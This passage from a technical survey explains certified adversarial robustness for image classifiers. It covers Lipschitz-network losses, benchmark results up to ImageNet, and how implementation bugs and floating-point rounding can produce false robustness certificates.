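Suppose a network gives the correct class A a logit of 1.0, class B 0.9 and class C 0.85, and the required margin ε·K is 0.2 for each pair of classes. The prediction is correct but can't be certified, because A's logit is only 0.1 above B's and 0.15 above C's.

GloRo adds an abstain class with a logit of 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, and the loss is 1.35. The gradient lowers logit B with strength 0.52 and logit C with strength 0.22, although C is only slightly further behind, because the abstain class contributes only to B's gradient until B's logit falls below C's.

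EMMA adds 0.1 to B and 0.15 to C. All three logits are now 1.0, so the loss is ln 3, or 1.10, and training lowers both B and C, with a gradient of 1/3 on each. If C later falls to 0.6, its offset reaches the limit of 0.2, so its shifted logit is 0.8. The gradient on C drops to 0.29, and the gradient on B rises to 0.35.

In experiments with a 12-block LiResNet, EMMA's advantage grew with the number of classes. Compared with a GloRo loss modelled on the adversarial training method TRADES, it raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 66.2% to 66.3% on CIFAR-10, from 37.3% to 37.8% on CIFAR-100, and from 28.8% to about 30% on Tiny ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by 3.6 points on CIFAR-100 and by about 2 points on Tiny ImageNet, so EMMA partly trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy.

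Hu and colleagues also tried using the full offset for every class from the start, but this constrained the network more and gave worse results overall. As in IBP training, they gradually increased the training radius, from a tenth of the test radius to twice the test radius by halfway through training.

### What the temperature controls

In the cross-entropy with an offset, the temperature t determines how much training effort goes to images that already have a certificate. The image in the example has logits 1.0, 0.9 and 0.85. A second image with logits 1, 0 and 0 would have a margin five times the required 0.2. With t = 1, the gradient on the correct logit is 0.68 for the first image and 0.47 for the second. With t = 0.05, it is 0.91 for the first and about 0.0000002 for the second.

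A high temperature therefore keeps enlarging margins that are already sufficient for a small radius. This helps certified accuracy at large radii but makes training focus less on images that are hard to classify. Brau and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which higher temperatures raise certified accuracy at large radii but lower clean accuracy.

Béthune and colleagues studied the trade-off by multiplying the logits by a factor τ, an inverse temperature. This has the same effect as allowing a Lipschitz constant of τ. As τ approaches zero, the best classifier is the one with the largest average certificate, where certificates of misclassified inputs count as negative. Its error rate can be close to one half even when the two classes do not overlap. In a toy example with a large and a small cluster in each class, a low τ made the network treat the small clusters as noise.

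When the loss was tuned for accuracy instead, a small 1-Lipschitz convolutional network without residual connections or batch normalisation reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher than the clean accuracy of many much larger networks trained for certificates. Much of the drop in clean accuracy therefore comes from requiring large margins rather than from the Lipschitz limit. Béthune and colleagues partly blame the default setting τ = 1 for the poor reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks.

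Two older CIFAR-10 networks have almost equal certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 but differ by 16 points at 108/255. The largest AOL network, from the paper in which Prach and Lampert introduced the temperature, has 71.6% clean accuracy and certified accuracies of 64.0% and 49.0% at these radii. The largest CPL network has 78.5% clean accuracy and certified accuracies of 64.4% and 33.0% at the same radii. The different layers may also contribute to the gap.

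### Logit annealing

Lai and colleagues argue that a 1-Lipschitz network has too little capacity to give every image a large margin, so training should stop enlarging margins that are already large. An earlier loss, certificate regularisation, subtracts γ·max(M, 0) from the cross-entropy, where M is the margin. This term rewards extra margin at the same rate however large the margin already is, and it switches on abruptly when an image becomes correctly classified.

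Their logit annealing loss, which they use to train BRONet, multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the correct class becomes more probable:

loss = −T · (1 − p_y)^β · log p_y, where p = softmax((f − ξ·e_y)/T).

The usual settings are temperature T = 0.75, offset ξ = 2 and β = 5. The gradient on the correct logit is then 1.31 for an image with logits 1.0, 0.9 and 0.85, and 0.33, about a quarter as large, for one with logits 2, 0 and 0. Without the annealing factor, the two gradients would be 0.96 and 0.67.

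On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with ordinary cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularisation and 0.284 with logit annealing. The radii varied less with annealing than with certificate regularisation. In a small network of BRO layers, replacing cross-entropy with logit annealing raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 34.1% to 35.4% and barely changed clean accuracy.

It is unclear how much of this comes from annealing, because the new loss also adds an offset and a temperature. Lai and colleagues do not report results for β = 0, which would remove only the annealing. The strength of the annealing matters little across the values they tested. As β rose from 1 to 7, certified accuracy stayed between 35.5% and 35.7% at 36/255 and fell from 17.2% to 16.1% at 108/255.

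### Capacity

Lai and colleagues support their capacity argument with a bound from learning theory. They use a margin loss that falls from 1 at a margin of zero to 0 at a margin of τ, where τ is now a length and not the factor used by Béthune and colleagues. With high probability, its average over n training images satisfies

training margin loss ≥ error rate on new images − 2R − (a term that shrinks with n).

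R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels. For an L-Lipschitz network, R is at most L times the average length of an image, divided by τ. When R is low, training cannot make the margin loss small unless the error rate is small too.

This bound is very weak for real images. A uniformly grey CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of about 28, so for L = 1 and τ = 0.2 the limit on R is 140. The right-hand side may then be far below zero, which places no constraint on a loss between 0 and 1. The experiments give better evidence. In one, no training image had a margin above 2, even with more weight on certificate regularisation.

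Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels. This is compatible with the idea that such networks have limited capacity, because fitting labels requires only positive margins, which can be arbitrarily small in each region. Certifying a fixed radius requires margins above a fixed size, which the network has to reach with a limited slope. Hu and colleagues cite a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke that a smooth fit to d-dimensional data can need about d times as many weights as a fit without the smoothness requirement.

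Larger networks did help LiResNet, though only slightly. Widening it from 64 to 512 channels raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 64.6% to 66.9%.

The number of classes also affects accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained LiResNet at radius 1 on subsets of ImageNet with 100 to 1,000 classes. Going from 100 classes to 1,000 lowered the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network by about 10 points, but lowered the certified network's clean and certified accuracy by about 30 points each. Each additional class adds boundaries that training has to keep away from the images. Some ImageNet photographs also have wrong labels or show several objects, so a large margin for a single label makes little sense for them.

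### More data

A network with enough capacity can overfit its margins. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt, which mixes pixels by shifting channels, clean accuracy on the CIFAR datasets kept rising but certified accuracy eventually fell, a pattern known as robust overfitting. In CIFAR-10 networks trained without extra data, increasing the number of weights from 64 million to 256 million raised certified accuracy at radius 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2% but lowered it at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%.

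Training on images from diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, reduces this problem. For LiResNet, Hu and colleagues trained a diffusion model on each dataset's training images only and used it to generate a million labelled images. These made up half of each training batch. Certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by about three points on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

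Later networks gained more from newer diffusion models and larger sets of generated images. With four million generated images, BRONet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 70.6% to 78.3%. The extra data made more difference than the choice of layer. Lai and colleagues also tried seven types of convolutional layer in nearly the same architecture, all with generated images, and certified accuracy ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. LOT had the lowest accuracy, and memory limited it to two layers in the main part of the network.

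Real data appears to help much more. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with the logarithm of the training set's size. Doubling the set adds about 5%, so each further gain of this size needs twice as much data as the last. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so adding four million would double the set more than six times and raise accuracy by more than 30 points, but BRONet gained 7.7. The comparison is rough, since the trend has to flatten before accuracy reaches 100%.

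### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table compares LiResNet (2023), BRONet (2025) and LipNeXt (2026). The certified accuracies are for Euclidean radii, and the BRONet models were trained with logit annealing.

| Dataset | Network | Weights | Generated images | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet | 49 million | none | 81.3% | 66.9% | not reported |
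| | LiResNet | 49 million | 1 million | 82.1% | 70.1% | not reported |
| | BRONet | 68 million | none | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| | BRONet | 68 million | 4 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| | LipNeXt | 64 million | none | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| | LipNeXt | 256 million | none | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | LiResNet | 49 million | 1 million | 55.5% | 41.5% | not reported |
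| | BRONet | 68 million | none | 54.3% | 40.2% | 20.3% |
| | BRONet | 68 million | 1 million | 61.6% | 49.1% | 27.2% |
| | LipNeXt | 256 million | none | 57.4% | 44.1% | 22.2% |
| | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | LiResNet | 49 million | none | 44.6% | 30.6% | not reported |
| | LiResNet | 49 million | 1 million | 46.7% | 33.6% | not reported |
| | BRONet | 75 million | none | 41.2% | 29.0% | 12.1% |
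| | LipNeXt | 256 million | none | 45.5% | 35.0% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | LiResNet | 86 million | none | 45.6% | 35.0% | not reported |
| | BRONet | 86 million | none | 49.3% | 37.6% | 19.6% |
| | BRONet | 86 million | 2 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | 21.6% |
| | LipNeXt | 1 billion | none | 55.9% | 40.3% | not reported |
| | LipNeXt | 2 billion | none | 57.0% | 41.2% | not reported |

LipNeXt has the highest certified accuracy at 36/255 on all four datasets. Size explains part of its lead. Among CIFAR-10 networks with about 65 million weights and no generated images, it is only 0.6 points ahead of BRONet at this radius, though 3.4 points ahead at 108/255. With generated images, the largest LipNeXt leads BRONet at 36/255 by 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.1 on CIFAR-100, but at 108/255 it leads by little more than a point on both. Among CIFAR-10 networks trained without generated images, the AOL network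 has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255, at 49.0%.

Scores for the same architecture can differ by several points between papers. Lai and colleagues retrained a later, larger version of LiResNet without generated images. On CIFAR-10, it reached 69.8% at 36/255, almost three points above the original result and less than one point below BRONet. On Tiny ImageNet, it reached 26.2%, compared with 30.6% in the original paper. BRONet's 29.0% lies between those two results, so the evidence that it outperforms LiResNet on that dataset is weak.

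1-Lipschitz networks lose more clean accuracy on some datasets than on others. According to Hu and colleagues, the best ordinary networks score in the high nineties on both CIFAR datasets. The largest LipNeXt model scores within a few points of them on CIFAR-10 but more than 30 points lower on CIFAR-100.

### One to two billion weights

Hu and colleagues report that LiResNet was the first network with deterministic certificates on ImageNet. They checked all 50,000 validation images in less than a minute. Randomised smoothing certifies more images at the same radius, but about 0.1% of its certificates may be false, and each takes around 100,000 runs of the network.

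LipNeXt increased the number of weights more than tenfold and raised certified accuracy at 36/255 to 41.2%, 3.6 points above BRONet when neither uses generated images. But BRONet trained with two million generated images reaches 40.7% with less than a twentieth of the weights, so extra data raised accuracy nearly as much as extra weights did. Hu and colleagues do not report results for a billion-weight network trained with generated images.

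The change was larger at radius 1, about seven times the usual test radius. The networks for this radius were trained separately because the best settings differ. LiResNet had reached 18.8% clean and 14.2% certified accuracy, while LipNeXt with two billion weights reached 41.0% and 22.4%. Nearly half of LipNeXt's correct predictions have no certificate at this radius.

Hu and colleagues tested how accuracy depends on size by training LipNeXt at radius 1 on 400 ImageNet classes. They kept the depth at 32 blocks and widened the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels, which multiplied the number of weights by 16. Certified accuracy rose from 22.9% to 30.0%, gaining between 1.6 and 2.0 points with each doubling of the weights, with no sign of levelling off. On the full dataset, going from one to two billion weights added 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 points at radius 36/255, and doubled the training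 time.

Depth helped less. At a fixed width of 2,048 channels, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 blocks to 26.9% with 64, then stayed about the same with 128. With the total fixed at a billion weights, 32 blocks gave the best result.

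## How much overestimation remains, and when a computed certificate is wrong

Certified accuracy can be low because a network is not robust or because the bound is too loose to prove that it is. Attacks help separate these causes. If an attack finds a misclassified point in the perturbation ball, no sound bound can certify the image, so overestimation can prevent certification only when both the attack and the proof fail. The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the share of images lost to overestimation. The true share may be smaller because attacks can miss misclassified points.

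### Networks trained on interval bounds

Mao and colleagues measured the certified accuracy of their CTBENCH networks with a complete verifier. To measure the networks' accuracy under attack, they combined PGD with the verifier's own search for counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 93.80% | 94.30% | 0.50 |
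| | MTL-IBP | 93.90% | 94.55% | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 55.99% | 56.10% | 0.11 |
| | SABR | 63.61% | 65.56% | 1.95 |
| | MTL-IBP | 64.41% | 67.69% | 3.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 35.28% | 35.48% | 0.20 |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.41% | 36.02% | 0.61 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 19.82% | 19.84% | 0.02 |
| | MTL-IBP | 27.73% | 28.49% | 0.76 |

The gap is at most half a point after plain IBP training and reaches 3.28 points with MTL-IBP. These figures depend on the complete verifier. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* checks a different set of MTL-IBP networks with three verifiers and shows that interval bounds alone can be far looser. ImageNet64 is ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

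| Benchmark | IBP alone | Better of CROWN and IBP | Complete verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 92.45% | 92.45% | 93.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.00% | 51.35% | 63.24% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.64% | 34.64% | 35.44% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 0.11% | 23.65% | 26.09% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 1.41% | 10.87% | 12.13% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, interval bounds certify no test images, even though training included the IBP loss. The loss had a weight α of only 0.004, compared with 0.5 at 8/255. Such a small weight leaves the boxes very wide but apparently makes the network simple enough for case splitting to succeed.

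Certified training closes most of the gap, but a network with a small gap can still withstand fewer attacks than an adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the adversarially trained network in CTBENCH withstood attacks on 72.41% of images, 4.7 points more than the network trained with MTL-IBP, a certified training method. The difference on Tiny ImageNet was also 4.7 points.

### Networks trained on Lipschitz bounds

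Two studies report similar measurements for Lipschitz bounds on GloRo-trained networks with fully connected ReLU layers. These layers are not 1-Lipschitz, but the certificates also depend on a product of layer norms. Both report the share of all test images, including misclassified ones, that have a certificate.

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) certified 95.74% of MNIST test images at a Euclidean radius of 0.3. Only another 1.72% were undecided, meaning that they were not certified but attacks including PGD found no adversarial example. The undecided share is much larger on CIFAR-10. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) certified 46.12% of images at radius 0.141 and found adversarial examples for at least 33.4%. Murray takes the remaining 20.5% as a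 sign that the bound is loose.

This figure does not apply to networks such as BRONet and LipNeXt, whose orthogonal layers and length-preserving activations remove two causes of looseness that affect ordinary ReLU networks. These experiments do not show how much overestimation remains in such architectures.

Murray also tested DeepPoly, the relaxation that bounds each neuron with linear expressions, on networks trained for a Lipschitz bound. DeepPoly's task was easier because it only had to cover an l-infinity box inside the Euclidean ball. Even so, its certified accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 49.43%, compared with 79.54% for the Lipschitz bound. On CIFAR-10, DeepPoly did better, with 41.26% against 35.95%. A bound that uses one constant for the whole input space can therefore outperform a more detailed one if training has adapted the weights to it.

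### Scores that equal the distance to the boundary

The distance to the nearest adversarial example measures looseness in more detail than a count of images does. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance D and the certified radius is R, the true radius lies between R and D, so the certified radius is too small by a factor of at most D/R. For the ordinary MNIST network in the first section, the median attack distance was about eighty times the median certified radius.

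A signed-distance classifier is designed to achieve a factor of 1. Its score F is positive for one class and negative for the other, and |F(x)| equals the distance from x to the decision boundary. The earlier condition from Brau and colleagues, that the gradient has length 1 around the boundary, is enough for this if F is smooth there.

The score F falls by exactly 1 per unit of distance along a path that starts at a point x with a positive score and moves against the gradient. The path therefore reaches the boundary after a length of F(x), so the boundary is at most F(x) away. It is also at least F(x) away, because F is 1-Lipschitz. The certificate therefore equals the length of the smallest adversarial perturbation.

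For example, the function 1 − |x| classifies the points −2, 0 and 2 from the section on tighter relaxations, and its absolute value at each point is 1, the exact distance to the nearest boundary. A MaxMin network with weights of norm 1 can compute |x|, so its Lipschitz certificate covers every radius below 1 at all three points. IBP cannot certify all of these radii at the three points for any ReLU network.

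With more than two classes, the certificate is exact only if the difference between the two leading logits falls at the maximum rate of √2 all the way to the boundary. The difference may fall more slowly even if each logit has a gradient of length 1.

### Comparing results in different norms

Most certified accuracies for IBP-based training refer to l-infinity balls, and most for 1-Lipschitz networks refer to Euclidean balls. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs. If each changes by 2/255, the perturbation has Euclidean length

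√3072 × 2/255 ≈ 0.435.

A Euclidean certificate therefore covers the whole l-infinity ball only if its radius is at least 0.435. At the common test radius of 36/255, it covers l-infinity changes only up to 0.65/255. A Euclidean perturbation can also fall entirely on one input coordinate, so an l-infinity certificate at 2/255 guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 2/255. Covering the Euclidean ball of radius 36/255 would require an l-infinity certificate at 36/255, which is 4.5 times the largest l-infinity radius usually tested on CIFAR-10.

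A Euclidean ball of radius 108/255, or 0.424, contains all l-infinity changes up to 1.95/255, so certified accuracy at this radius can be compared almost directly with l-infinity results at 2/255. The largest LipNeXt network reaches 55.8% at this radius, so its certified accuracy at 1.95/255 in the l-infinity norm is at least 55.8%. AD-CERT, the distillation method, reaches 65.08% at 2/255, but its clean accuracy is 13.5 points lower. LipNeXt has the advantage of generated training images, but its certificates must also cover many perturbations outside the l-infinity ball.

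SortNet is 1-Lipschitz in the l-infinity norm, so its certified accuracy can be compared directly with that of networks trained on verification bounds. Neither approach is better at every radius and on every dataset. SortNet leads on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but on ImageNet64 at 1/255, De Palma and colleagues report 9.54% certified accuracy for SortNet and 13.30% for Exp-IBP.

### Cost and scale

Training times are only roughly comparable because the hardware differs. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma and colleagues trained MTL-IBP in 4.9 hours on one Titan V processor. They list published times of 11 hours for SortNet and 39 hours for STAPS, which combines a small interval box with attacks inside the network. On ImageNet64, MTL-IBP took about four days and SortNet more than seven. LipNeXt needs far more hardware. Hu and colleagues trained the largest ImageNet network on two machines with eight H100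 processors each.

Certification times differ more clearly. A complete verifier may spend many minutes on one image, and De Palma and colleagues set the limit at 1,800 seconds. Lipschitz certificates need only one run of the network per image. On a laptop, Murray's certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image, even with an allowance for rounding errors.

IBP-based training has reached ImageNet64 with a seven-layer network, while 1-Lipschitz networks have reached full ImageNet with two billion weights. The larger scale does not imply a stronger guarantee for each pixel. If every input value of a 224 × 224 photograph changes at once, a Euclidean radius of 36/255 covers a change of only 0.09/255 in each.

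### Estimating the spectral norm from below and above

Overestimation makes certificates too small, but a bound below the true value can make them false. Lipschitz certifiers usually compute the spectral norm of a layer's matrix M by power iteration, which can produce such a bound. Power iteration starts with a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, which turns it towards the direction that M stretches most. It then returns ‖Mv‖/‖v‖. The spectral norm is the largest value of this ratio over all nonzero vectors, so every estimate is exact or too low.

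Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It starts with M_0 = M and computes

M_(k+1) = M_kᵀM_k.

Each step squares the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm, the root of the sum of squared entries, is never smaller than the spectral norm, so

‖M‖ ≤ ‖M_k‖_F^(1/2^k)

after any number of steps k. For the matrix diag(2, 1), whose spectral norm is 2, the two methods give the following values, with power iteration starting from (1, 1).

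| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

If power iteration starts from (0, 1) instead, it returns 1 however long it runs. Small errors also compound across layers. If the estimates for ten layers are each 2% too low, their product is 18% too low and the certified radii are 22% too large.

Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) compared Gram iteration with power iteration in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*. In one test, Gram iteration converged to numerical precision in fewer than 12 steps, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. Each Gram step takes more computation because it multiplies whole matrices. For a convolution with circular padding, the method bounds the spectral norm of the small matrix at each frequency and takes the largest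 bound.

The entries of M_k soon become too large for a computer to store, so the program rescales the matrix at every step. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024), which extends the method to other matrix norms, notes that the result is an upper bound only if the program undoes the rescaling at the end.

### False certificates from a published implementation

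Tobler and colleagues found that GloRo's published code could issue false certificates for reasons other than the direction of the estimate. During power iteration, the code divides each vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹ to avoid division by zero. If a layer's weights are very small, the vector can be shorter than 10⁻⁹. The division then doesn't restore its length to 1, and the estimated norm becomes much too small.

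To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last. These changes cancel, so the network kept its predictions and its true sensitivity. GloRo's code nevertheless reported 98.42% certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the test images the code had certified as robust.

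Another error affected inputs for which all logits are equal. Such an input lies on a decision boundary, so an arbitrarily small change can alter the prediction. When the code searched for the runner-up class, it excluded every class whose logit equalled the highest one. This left no other class to compare, so the code certified the input at every radius. Gradient descent was enough to find such inputs for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

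Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about its programs. It uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, and has a machine-checked proof that its certificates hold for a network computed in exact arithmetic. Its certified share was only 0.02 points below that of GloRo's code on MNIST and 0.30 points below on CIFAR-10. Computing the bounds for the CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours. Murray later reduced this to 19.5 seconds by running Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and adding a bound on the rounding error.

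### Rounding errors in the network

Even an exact certifier can issue a false certificate if the network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result to a limited number of digits. Rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two almost identical inputs, so the computed network has no Lipschitz constant that could account for the error.

Murray found false certificates from the verified certifier for 32-bit networks, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard radii, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates for the three networks as trained.

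An attacker who controls the weights can change this. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic these changes almost cancel. But near one million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 1/16 apart, so rounding removes much of the information in the neurons' outputs. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of them at radius 0.3. Murray found adversarial examples within that radius for 24 of these. The same method produced 370 false certificates on CIFAR-10, 7.9% of those issued.

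Murray's remedy is to require

margin > L·ε + E,

where L is the Lipschitz bound for the margin and E bounds the rounding errors at the image and throughout the ball. On MNIST, this reduced the certified share only from 95.74% to 95.50%. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%. Measuring the rounding error at each image with a 64-bit run, along with the size of the values inside the network, raised it again to 32.95%. E is itself a worst-case bound and can overestimate. It is especially costly on CIFAR-10 because it grows with the length of the image vector, which is large there compared with the certified radius.

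Interval methods need a similar precaution. At every operation, the program has to round lower limits down and upper limits up, or the box may exclude values that the network can produce. This extra width grows through the later layers. For the CIFAR-10 network, accounting for 32-bit rounding reduced DeepPoly's certified accuracy from 41.26% to 3.00%, even though the calculation left out some of the error. In 64-bit arithmetic, neither method lost any certificates when rounding was included.

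Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations. Murray lists α,β-CROWN among them. Complete verifiers are especially vulnerable because they have no overestimation to offset small errors. Murray describes how Jia and Rinard obtained false certificates from complete verifiers by choosing images almost exactly at distance ε from the decision boundary.

### Low-precision networks

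With 16-bit numbers, rounding errors become too large for these proofs. Neither Murray's certifier nor the DeepPoly comparison certified any image for networks running in float16. Murray's bound is useful only if the number of inputs to each layer, multiplied by the largest relative rounding error, stays well below 1. For float16 that error is 1/2,048, so the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image give a product of 1.5. Bfloat16, which Hu and colleagues use to train LipNeXt, has a relative rounding error of up to 1/256, and LipNeXt's layers have a thousand or more channels.

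A network trained in bfloat16 can still have a valid certificate, because the certificate concerns the finished weights. A program can check their norms in 64-bit arithmetic and run the network at higher precision. Even small errors are worth checking for, because if a hundred layers each had a norm of 1.001, radii computed with L = 1 could be about 10% too large.

Many processors multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32-bit arithmetic, which reduces the rounding error. Murray proposes extending the proof to this mixed arithmetic, so that networks could keep much of the speed of low precision and still have sound certificates.
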